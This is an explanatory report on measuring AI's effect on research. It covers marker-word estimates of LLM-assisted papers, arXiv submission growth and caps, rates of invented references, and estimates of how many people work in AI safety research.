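| Text examined | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Random 255 words of the Discussion | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| Random 255 words of the Methods | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |
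| Random 255 words from anywhere in the paper | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

The 89% is the share of papers with AI help somewhere in the text, not the share of text that AI wrote. By the same method, only 40% of random passages showed signs of AI help.

The method detects help with wording, but it can't distinguish a light polish from a full draft. Gray (2025) points out in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that both leave the same kinds of words behind. If a biologist runs an experiment, writes it up in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it, the paper will probably count as AI-assisted. It won't count if the biologist writes every sentence, even if an AI system designed the experiment and analysed the data. The 89% is therefore evidence about the diffusion of AI as a writing aid, and very weak evidence about whether AI can do research.

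Surveys give some support to the high figure. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, more than 70% of respondents used AI to help with writing. That share need not match the share of AI-assisted papers, since one co-author using a chatbot is enough to make a paper AI-assisted, while people who use AI may not use it on every paper.

### Astronomy, and the trouble with longer papers

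Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, found a flaw in this approach. They applied the formula to full texts with 38 marker words and got an AI-assisted share of 47% for 2025. But they got 51% with ten neutral words, including "galaxy" and "temperature", which should have given a share near zero.

They attribute this to longer papers. The median text in their sample grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. A word that occurs at random once every 5,000 words on average would appear in 59% of 4,500-word papers and 72% of 6,400-word papers, even with no change in writing style. Extending the earlier trend removes this effect only if papers keep getting longer at the same pace.

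This problem may affect the biomedical estimates less. Holzwarth and colleagues sampled random passages of a fixed length, so longer papers can't explain why the AI-assisted share of Discussion passages rose from 10% to 68%. Gray ran a similar check on Dimensions, a database that covers all research fields. In 2024, the share of papers with at least two of eight marker words was 12 percentage points above its earlier trend, compared with 0.6 points for papers that mentioned red, blue or yellow. But the 89% estimate comes from whole papers, without a fixed length or a comparison with color words.

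Saad and Ting avoided the problem by counting how often marker words occurred per word of text. They analysed 207,111 papers posted to arXiv's astronomy section between 2015 and mid-2026. Papers from before 2020 showed how often unassisted authors used the markers, and 392 papers whose authors declared AI use showed the rate in assisted writing. If all papers together use marker words at *R* times the unassisted rate, and AI-assisted papers use them at *E* times that rate, then

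*a* = (*R* − 1) ÷ (*E* − 1)

For 2025, *R* was 2.6, and this simple calculation gave an AI-assisted share of 61%. The researchers' full statistical model, which also allowed for differences between subfields and changes in ordinary vocabulary, gave 20% for 2024, 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026.

The 54% estimate has a statistical margin of eight points either way, but it is more sensitive to the trend assumed in the absence of AI. Marker words were already becoming more common in astronomy before 2020, and the 54% assumes that this rise would have continued without AI. Assuming instead that it would have stopped in 2020 gives an estimate of about 80%. Every version of the model that Saad and Ting tried gave at least 36%.

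### When marker words fade

A marker word becomes less useful if authors learn to remove it or if newer models stop overusing it. Suppose a steady 40% of papers are written with AI assistance, and 10% of the other papers contain the marker. At first, 80% of AI-assisted papers contain it, so it appears in 38% of all papers (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10%). Later, only 50% of AI-assisted papers contain it, and the overall share falls to 26%. The lower bound on AI use drops from 31% to 18%. Both bounds are correct, but anyone who read them as a trend would think that AI use had fallen by more than 40% when it hadn't changed.

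Gray reports that authors began to avoid several well-known marker words in spring 2024, when studies of those words were getting wide attention. In astronomy papers, "delve" peaked that year and has since fallen back towards its old level, but "underscore" was still rising in 2026.

Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, measured how much the choice of model matters. Korean journals usually print an English abstract beside the Korean one. The share of these English abstracts with at least one of 33 well-known markers fell from 40.9% in 2025 to 31.7% in 2026. Over the same period, the share with at least one of 47 words chosen for their excess in 2026 rose from 48.5% to 64.0%. Lee also had three models write English abstracts from the titles of articles published in 2019:

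| Abstracts | Contain one of the 33 well-known markers | Contain one of the 47 markers chosen for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real, 2022 | 10% | 9% |
| By EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model from 2024 | 100% | 95% |
| By GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026 | 26% | 76% |
| By Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model from 2026 | 40% | 78% |
| Real, 2026 | 30% | 64% |

For the older list, *m* ranges from 26% to 100%, depending on the model. The test used only 59 to 99 abstracts per model, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

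Researchers who choose new markers every year may pick words that rose by luck in their sample. To avoid this, Lee chose the words in one half of the journals and measured them in the other. With Holzwarth and colleagues' formula, this gave an AI-assisted share of 72% for Korean abstracts in 2026. The share was 81% when Lee set the cut-off for the word list on the same journals used for the measurement, though part of that difference may be chance.

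Saad and Ting handled fading by using the declared papers to track *m*. In the example above, a researcher might find the marker in 80% of declared papers at first and 50% later. The AI-assisted share is then (38 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 40% in the first period and (26 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10) = 40% in the second, so the false decline disappears. The astronomy model similarly updates its rate of marker-word use for assisted writing every quarter. It estimates that AI-assisted papers used marker words at 3.5 times the ordinary rate in 2023 and 1.5 times in 2026.

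This method works only if authors who declare AI use write like those who use AI without declaring it. If papers that declare AI use contained marker words at twice the rate of undeclared AI-assisted papers, the estimate for 2025 would rise by 22 points. At half the rate, it would fall by four.

The 87% for early 2026 is less reliable than the 2025 figure, because when the marker is weak, any mistake in the projection changes the estimate more. For 2026, Saad and Ting put the whole literature at about 2.5 times its background rate and declared papers at about three times theirs. The simple formula then gives 75%.

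### People may be picking up the words themselves

In all these estimates, any excess use of marker words counts as AI use. But scientists now read a lot of AI-assisted prose and may have started to use its vocabulary on their own. Lee cites research which found that speakers on podcasts and in academic talks abruptly began using words such as "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release. Such imitation would raise *q* and make the estimates too high, as it would for the code classifier.

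Kobak and colleagues say their method can't separate imitation from direct use of AI, but they expect imitation to be much smaller and slower. Some people also avoid words that have become known as signs of AI, which lowers *q*. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger.

Some evidence suggests that direct use of AI matters more than imitation. *Lexical Diffusion* (2026) compared the Discussion sections of ophthalmology articles whose authors had declared AI writing help with those of articles whose authors hadn't. The declared articles had about six more AI-associated terms per 1,000 words, while ordinary academic terms were equally common in both groups. If the AI-associated terms had just become fashionable, both groups should have used them about equally. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the increase among authors who hadn't declared AI help came from imitation.

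Marker words also tend to appear together in the same papers. In Kousha and Thelwall's data, the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. That would happen if a model rewrote whole papers, and is less likely if researchers picked up the words one at a time. But an author who had absorbed the entire style could produce the same pattern. Lee's comparison of models is harder to explain by imitation, because the words that have risen most recently are the ones the newest models favour.

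### Comparing countries and institutions

Siler's *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (*PNAS*, 2026) analysed 7.3 million articles from four publishers. Siler scored each article on how often it used 228 words that became much more common after 2022. He estimated that 57% of articles showed AI influence in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Rates were higher at lower-ranked institutions than at elite universities, and higher at young for-profit publishers than at their competitors.

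According to Lee's summary, Topaz and Bahl objected that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many papers are AI-assisted, and that Siler shouldn't use it to explain who adopts AI. Holzwarth and colleagues think 57% is too low, because Siler's method assumes that human and AI-assisted articles never use the marker words at the same rate.

Topaz and Bahl's objection is much more serious for comparisons between groups than for overall growth. As with the country ranking for AI-written code, two groups that use AI equally often can get different estimates if the method misses more of one group's use. Kobak and colleagues raise this possibility for countries, because native English speakers may be better at noticing and removing unnatural words.

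Countries also differ in how common the words were before ChatGPT. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 82% of Chinese biomedical papers were AI-assisted in 2025, compared with 28% of British ones. In 2022, 91% of British papers already contained at least one of the words, compared with 75% of Chinese papers. This makes the British estimate very sensitive to the projection. If the projected British share were one percentage point higher, the estimate would fall from 28% to about 16%. The same change for China would lower its estimate by only about a point.

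Lee tried to calibrate the Korean results by testing how different kinds of AI help change an abstract. If models drafted the AI-assisted abstracts, the observed vocabulary implies that these made up between 77% and 97% of all abstracts from 2026. If models only polished them lightly, even a share of 100% couldn't produce so many marker words. Because nobody knows what mixture of drafting and polishing Korean authors use, Lee gives more weight to a lower bound of 33%, which doesn't depend on that mixture.

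### Few authors declare it

Saad and Ting found declarations of AI use in only 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025, or about one for every 66 papers they estimate to be AI-assisted. They checked a random sample of 150 papers in which their search had found no declaration, and none had one. A sample of that size can't rule out missed declarations in up to 2% of papers, in which case the ratio would be closer to 19 to one. Gray found a similar gap across all fields. He found declarations in 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024 in the Web of Science database, or 0.06%, but he estimates that AI helped with more than 10% of that year's papers.

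Most authors who don't disclose their use of AI are probably breaking no rules, because many publishers don't require them to disclose help with copy-editing. The disclosures that do exist may misrepresent how authors use AI. Gray reports that about 80% of them mention proofreading or editing and 3.5% mention generating text, a ratio of 23 to one. But in a 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft, a ratio of less than four to one. Authors therefore seem much less willing to disclose that AI wrote their text than that it corrected their English.

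## Counting papers on arXiv after AI made them cheap

Word frequencies can show that AI helped with the wording of papers, but most people who use papers as a trace count them to judge how much research a field is doing, how fast it is moving and which countries lead it. Like commit counts, these totals become less reliable as AI reduces the work behind each paper.

### Comparing countries and tracing researchers

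To compare countries, analysts assign each paper to the countries where its authors work. If a paper has two authors in China and one in the United States, whole counting adds one paper to each country's total. Fractional counting credits China with two-thirds of a paper and the United States with one-third. Whole counting therefore favours countries whose researchers often write papers with colleagues abroad.

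The ranking also depends on whether analysts count all papers or only the most cited. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put China first in 2023 with 23.2% of the world's AI publications and 22.6% of the citations, so the average Chinese paper received about 97% as many citations as the average paper worldwide. But American institutions had contributed the most papers to the 100 most cited over the previous three years. Total output is a rough indication of how many active researchers a country has, while the top 100 is a better guide to where influential ideas come from. Neither measure includes work that companies keep private.

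Faster writing with AI could change countries' shares of papers even if their research stays the same. If AI saves more time for people who don't normally write in English, their countries' shares will rise.

Author lists can show where a laboratory's staff came from. The Hoover Institution's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced where more than 200 authors on five papers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had studied and worked. More than half had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions. This is good evidence that China can train such researchers itself. It doesn't show what each author contributed, and the method doesn't work for a company that publishes little.

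### Submissions double in two years

ArXiv's monthly submissions doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, growing about 10% a year. They then nearly doubled again in two years, growing about 40% a year to reach 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions first passed 30,000 in March 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), so they grew by about a third in the next six months.

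Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years, as Avasthi (2026) notes in a critique of arXiv's new rules. Gault (2026) reports the sixfold rise for all of computer science, which is almost certainly a mistake. Unless other fields shrank, that would mean computer science, arXiv's largest field, supplied less than a fifth of its papers in 2024.

Other categories show much less acceleration. The economist who writes as paulgp found that annual growth rose from 14% in 2022–24 to 19% in 2024–26 in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics, but stayed at 18% in machine learning. The AI and machine learning categories overlap in subject, so part of the sixfold rise may come from authors choosing a different category.

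The official series may also understate the growth in submissions, because it seems to count only papers that arXiv accepted. ArXiv describes the figures on its *Monthly Submissions* page as submissions received, and gave a total of 2,980,812 up to 12 March 2026. Adding the 2,431 articles that arXiv took over from elsewhere gives exactly the number of articles available on the site, which wouldn't happen if the total included rejected papers. Rejection rates have climbed, according to CERN Courier (2026), so the number of papers that people tried to post has probably grown even faster.

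### A false doubling in theoretical physics

Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, reported what looked like an early sign of the surge in papers. He searched hep-th, arXiv's category for theoretical high-energy physics, and found 780 papers for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025. The counts for January and early February had risen even more, by over 70%.

A reader pointed out that arXiv's search uses the date of a paper's latest version by default, so a 2020 paper revised in December 2025 would count as a December 2025 paper. When Woit searched by original submission date, the December count rose only 5%, from 815 to 855, and the count for January and early February rose about 13%. He withdrew his conclusion. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, repeated the searches with Claude Code and also found that the doubling largely disappeared.

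This error produces an apparent surge in recent months even when the number of new papers is constant. Suppose authors post 100 papers every month and revise each one three months later. A search by latest version returns 200 papers for each of the last three months, 100 new ones not yet revised and 100 older ones revised that month. It returns only 100 for each earlier month, because the papers first posted then are now counted three months later. Fowlie (2026) simulated a steady flow of about 250 papers a month and got the same kind of surge.

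The error doesn't affect arXiv's own totals, which count new submissions. But anyone who collects data through the search page can easily repeat it, and the result will look like the flood of AI papers that many people expect.

### Invented references

Invented references offer a partial check on the quality of the extra papers, because language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist and a careful author would notice. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science) and PubMed Central.

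They searched for each title in two large databases of research papers, which matched 95.1% of the references. For the rest, they removed non-academic sources, corrected titles that their software had misread and searched Google Scholar. Some real references still had no match. The researchers therefore treated the unmatched share before ChatGPT as ordinary error and counted only the excess, much as other researchers did with marker words. These are the estimates for August 2025:

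| Source | Share of references invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four sources gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer fabricated citations, identifying 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). That is half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in a single month, although the *Lancet* study examined about 2.5 million papers from the same archive. The *Lancet* study identified particular citations, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess, which could include real papers that had become harder to match. The two studies agree more closely that fabricated citations are rising. The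 Next Web reports that the share of papers with a fabricated citation in the *Lancet* study rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. The share of arXiv papers with some, but at most 10%, of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Removing the worst papers would therefore barely change arXiv's totals. But the data end in August 2025, so they can't be used to tell whether the papers behind the 2026 surge are worse.

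ArXiv's moderators keep out some invented references. References in the manuscripts they rejected were 4.5 times as likely to be invented as those in accepted ones. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got through, because moderators don't systematically check reference lists.

The study also suggests that output per author has become less comparable over time. Before 2023, last authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers than similar authors. By 2025 the gap had largely closed. Citations are changing too, since even the real references in these papers favour authors who were already productive and highly cited. If authors cite what a model suggests, citation counts partly reflect which papers the model tends to suggest, so they are less useful for adjusting inflated paper counts.

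### ArXiv changes its rules

ArXiv tightened its rules four times in a year:

- **October 2025:** Computer science reviews and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors submit them, under the policy in *Attention Authors* (2025).
- **January 2026:** New authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author. Previously, Gault reports, an academic e-mail address was enough.
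- **May 2026:** Authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains clear proof that they didn't check an AI system's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover instructions.
- **October 2026:** Each person may submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time.

All four rules should reduce the number of papers or delay them, so the growth up to September 2026 happened despite the first three. The first rule also changes what the computer science count includes, because a survey article that once appeared immediately may now appear months later or not at all.

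A section chair must confirm each ban. Reese Richardson, a research integrity specialist at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that thousands of papers a year could qualify and that arXiv would struggle to judge them all. The ban may still make invented references a worse measure of quality, because an author can use a program to find and delete them without checking the rest of the paper.

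### What a cap does to the count

The cap that took effect on 1 October limits the person who submits a paper and ignores the co-authors. If person *i* would like to submit *x*ᵢ papers in a month, the most that arXiv can receive from everyone is the sum of min(*x*ᵢ, 2). In this invented example, the cap cuts the total by a quarter although it affects only 2% of submitters:

| Submitters | Papers each wants to submit | Total without cap | Total with cap |
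|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 80 | 2 | 160 | 160 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 40 |
| **1,000** | | **1,460** | **1,100** |

ArXiv's total rose 4.4% in October to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. That is close to the average monthly growth since March, so the cap had no obvious effect on the trend.

One explanation is that co-authors divided the submissions among themselves. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would do this, and Avasthi points out that arXiv's guidance tells co-authors to coordinate who submits. In the example, 180 co-authors who had submitted nothing themselves could submit the 20 prolific authors' other 360 papers. The total would return to 1,460 with no change in anyone's writing.

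More people may also have started submitting, or people who used to submit one paper may have begun to submit two. Journal submissions grew too. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500.

Or the cap may have mostly blocked papers that the series would never have included. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's. If moderators were already rejecting most of those papers, and the series counts only accepted ones, blocking them would leave the total unchanged. The total might even rise for a while as moderators cleared the backlog.

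A rush to submit before the cap can't explain much, because arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect. A rush would also have raised September's total and lowered October's.

Researchers could test the other explanations, since each paper's arXiv page names its submitter. If co-authors were sharing out submissions, many people would have submitted for the first time in October, on papers with a co-author who had reached the limit. If the growth came from new researchers, more papers would have only new authors.

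The cap also makes the total slightly more informative about how many people submit. If arXiv allowed no exceptions, the 42,152 papers came from at least 21,076 submitters. In September, a much smaller group could have submitted the total. Under the cap, submissions can't more than double from October's level unless more people submit, though the additional submitters could be recruited co-authors.

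### 722 manuscripts in one day

Five days after the cap began, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

OpenAI seems to have published them in its own repository. Willison (2026) reproduces a comment from a Hacker News discussion of "openai/math", a name in the form that GitHub uses for repositories, and the company had put an earlier set of proofs in a repository named openai/ten-proofs. Under arXiv's cap, posting all 722 to arXiv in October would have taken 361 submitters, and one person would have needed 30 years. Most of them are therefore very unlikely to be in October's total, and all 722 together would have made up only 1.7% of it.

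A count of papers also gives every manuscript the same weight. Jake Boggan, whose comment Willison reproduces, had spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a problem in graph theory. The model's proof of the conjecture would add one to the count, and so would a paper reporting a minor result split off from a larger study.

The release date is just as poor a guide to capability. The model could solve these problems before 6 October, but none of its manuscripts were public until OpenAI decided to publish them. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. The increase from ten problems to 372 in about two months could reflect a better model, more attempts, or a decision to publish a larger share of the successes.

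The number of attempts would help separate these explanations. Willison noted in August that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. For the October release, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. Without a comparable figure for August, the two releases can't show how much the success rate improved.

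## Estimating how many people can do alignment research

No register lists the people who can do alignment research, so researchers estimate their number from papers about AI safety, the staff of organisations that work on it, and what the leading AI companies publish. AI safety is broader than alignment and usually includes protection against accidents and misuse, so none of these traces isolates alignment.

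### What counts as a safety paper

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The country figures in *AI safety*, a page of ETO's online research almanac, imply a total of about 56,000 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. An earlier edition, *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025), found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research.

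These totals are large partly because the definition is broad. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real use with few harmful side effects. That covers alignment with human intentions, but also unwanted bias, explainability and robustness (whether a system still works on unusual or hostile inputs). It usually excludes public policy, theoretical arguments about what fairness means, and research agendas. The definition would probably include a test of whether a car's camera recognises pedestrians in fog, but not an alignment team's five-year research plan.

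The German engineering company Bosch is therefore among the ten companies with the most safety articles, with 93, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Bosch's authors may be very good at testing driver-assistance systems but not know how to find out whether a language model is deceiving its users.

Even people who share a definition apply it differently. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to build the classifier used for the count. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of those articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

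### Small error rates and a rare subject

Safety papers are a small part of AI research, so the base-rate problem that affects detectors of agent commits applies here too. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers are about safety, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. The first row of this table shows the result, and the other two show what happens if the literature grows:

| | All AI papers | True safety papers | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
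|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 980 | 2,780 |
| Safety papers double | 100,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 960 | 4,560 |
| Only other AI papers grow | 200,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,980 | 3,780 |

At the starting point, safety appears to make up 2.8% of AI research when its true share is 2%, and about a third of the flagged papers are not about safety. When the number of safety papers doubles, the count of flagged papers rises by only 64%. In the last row, the count rises by 36% even though the number of safety papers stays the same. This is a real danger because arXiv submissions are growing so fast.

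ETO's classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% in testing. Together with its other published scores, these imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. Its rate of wrong flags must be much lower across all AI research, because it flags only about 2% of articles there. The test set included articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, which are harder to classify than ordinary ones.

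The total depends on the error rate on ordinary AI articles, which the test scores don't show. The true share of safety research is about 1.9% if that rate is 0.5%, and about 1.3%, a third lower, if it is 1%. Outsiders could check the rate by reading a random sample of the flagged articles, since the project releases its safety label for articles in OpenAlex, an open database, according to ETO's *Documentation* for a companion dataset.

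### A narrower count at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count from mid-2026, uses a definition closer to alignment. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, by title and abstract. It put fairness, explainability and truthfulness in separate categories and labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

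False positives probably can't explain that rise. The model labelled only 0.3% of the 2019 papers as safety, so it can't have wrongly labelled more than 0.3% of that year's papers. At the same error rate, at least 8% of the 2026 papers would still be about safety. But the error rate may have grown as more ordinary papers about language models use safety vocabulary.

The share is higher than ETO's despite the narrower definition because these conferences are a selective part of AI research. Choosing a different part can raise the share further. In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) looked at 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six universities, and classed 1,178 (12.5%) as safety and reliability research.

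A broad definition also combines groups that rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety, which focuses on the risks of advanced systems, or ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias. The two groups' combined total would be a very poor estimate of how many people could join an alignment team.

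### Counting staff

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted people directly. His unit is the full-time equivalent, so two half-time researchers count as one. His two estimates are:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

For the 2025 estimate, McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations. He looked at their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications, and made what he called "an intuitive guess" at the number of staff working on safety. The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time equivalents, including 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

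Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at 18, against 10 on the list, and another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The list included the research group Apart twice. On the non-technical side, a member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of very advanced AI.

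McAleese agreed with the most important objection, which was that he had estimated only the number of people at AI safety organisations, while many people work on safety elsewhere. His estimate leaves out most Chinese groups, as well as university researchers who divide their time between alignment methods and ordinary work on language models. This gap appears to be large, because only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text in the 2026 conference data had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the study tracked. Dividing 600 by that share gives about 3,800 people. This figure is very crude, since the two lists of organisations differ and many of the outside authors probably work on safety only part of the time.

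Another reader noticed that each new edition had raised the figures for earlier years and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100% above the current estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. But a change in method caused part of the revision. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation grew steadily to its current size, while the 2025 model assumes that each always had its current staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded.

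The same assumption makes the estimate of the field's past size too high and the estimate of its growth too low. McAleese's curve for technical researchers grows 21% a year. Going from 300 researchers in 2022 to 600 in 2025 would require growth of 26% a year, but some of that increase comes from listing more organisations.

### What the companies publish

AI companies employ some of the best-known alignment researchers, so counting their papers may give some indication of where expertise is concentrated. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and arXiv. They included a paper if a company had published it on its own site or employed its first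 author, and if it was about how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found 80 papers. Its first version found only 61 because a coding error had excluded relevant arXiv papers, almost a quarter of the total. IAPS's summary gives the old figure.

Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. None were about controlling models that might be working against their developers, but people at the companies may still be able to do such research. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may withhold results that would help competitors or attackers, and that researchers may not want to spend time writing a paper.

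A later count shows how much the result depends on which sources are searched. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, up to 2025, and had a language model classify them by title. The share of Anthropic's posts classified as safety fell over time. A reader then pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't searched.

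The total number of papers a company publishes is also a misleading denominator. Another reader noted that AI companies publish little of their work on improving frontier language models, while Google DeepMind freely publishes research in other sciences. DeepMind's safety share therefore looks low for reasons unrelated to how many people work on safety there.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) includes blog posts as well as papers, and lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. The list is selective, and the reviewers concede that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems". A company could have 20 people working on a problem and almost no entries if they haven't yet produced anything publishable.

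### Which countries lead

ETO's three editions put the United States first and China second, but the size of the American lead changes a great deal:

| Edition | Years covered | Articles | American share | Chinese share | American share of most-cited tenth | Chinese share of most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2025 | 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
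| 2026 | 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*. Much of the American decline must be an artefact. These shares imply about 13,500 American articles in the second edition and 11,800 in the third, although the third edition shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Between the two editions, ETO rebuilt its records of where authors work and dropped a source that supplied about 7% of its publications. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains these changes and warned that some counts would fall.

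Missing data also lower the shares. In the latest edition, the ten leading countries together account for only 56% of articles, even though an article with authors in two countries counts for both. Many of the remaining articles probably have no recorded country. Comparing two countries avoids some of this problem. The United States had 1.7 times as many articles as China, but the gap is closing quickly because Chinese output grew by 365% over the period. By 2024, the two countries' growth rates had cut the American lead to about a third of its 2019 size.

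Further down, the ranking depends on whether we count all articles or only the most-cited 10%. India is fifth for all articles but eighth for the most-cited ones, where Singapore, which isn't in the top ten for all articles, is seventh.

A narrower definition can reverse which country leads. Suppose one country publishes 900 papers on robustness and fairness and 100 on alignment, and another publishes 300 and 200. The first leads by 1,000 to 500 if all these papers count, but trails by 100 to 200 if only alignment papers do. Something similar happens in real data when staff lists are used instead of papers. China has almost three times as many safety articles as the United Kingdom in ETO's data, but McAleese's technical list has only one clearly Chinese group, at Peking University. It has 10 researchers, a fifth of the staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither comparison establishes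 which country has more alignment expertise, because ETO omits articles published only in Chinese and McAleese missed Chinese groups that openly call themselves safety organisations.

### From papers to people

To turn papers into people, a researcher needs two more numbers:

researchers = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per researcher

If 1,000 papers published in a year have five authors each, and the average researcher appears on two of them, then 2,500 people wrote them. If AI agents take over enough of the coding and writing that each researcher appears on four papers a year, the same 2,500 people will produce 2,000 papers, and anyone who still assumes two papers per researcher will report 5,000 researchers. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, all from one model, are an extreme case of the same problem.

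AI agents may also change which skills count as expertise. If agents run the experiments, the scarce skills may be choosing which experiments to run and noticing when a result is wrong, and an author list doesn't show who has those skills.

Unpublished work, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep research findings internal, and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that the labs are drawing professors and students out of universities. A professor who publishes five alignment papers a year will disappear from the counts if she joins a company that publishes none of her work, even though she knows as much as before.

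Relabelling is harder to detect. When funding for safety research grows, a team that has always studied robustness can describe the same work as safety research in its abstract, and a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts may count it as such. At the three conferences, the share of safety papers with a link to a tracked organisation or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 16% in 2026. This could be because new people entered the field or because existing researchers changed their vocabulary. Checking the authors' earlier papers would help distinguish the two, since someone who published nearly the same method in 2021 without mentioning safety hasn't necessarily gained any new expertise.

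New entrants take time to appear in a count of paper authors. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists fellowships and courses for people outside the usual academic routes, and most of these programs require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications. If entrants take two years to publish a first paper, and the field grows by 21% a year, the count will be about a third too low.

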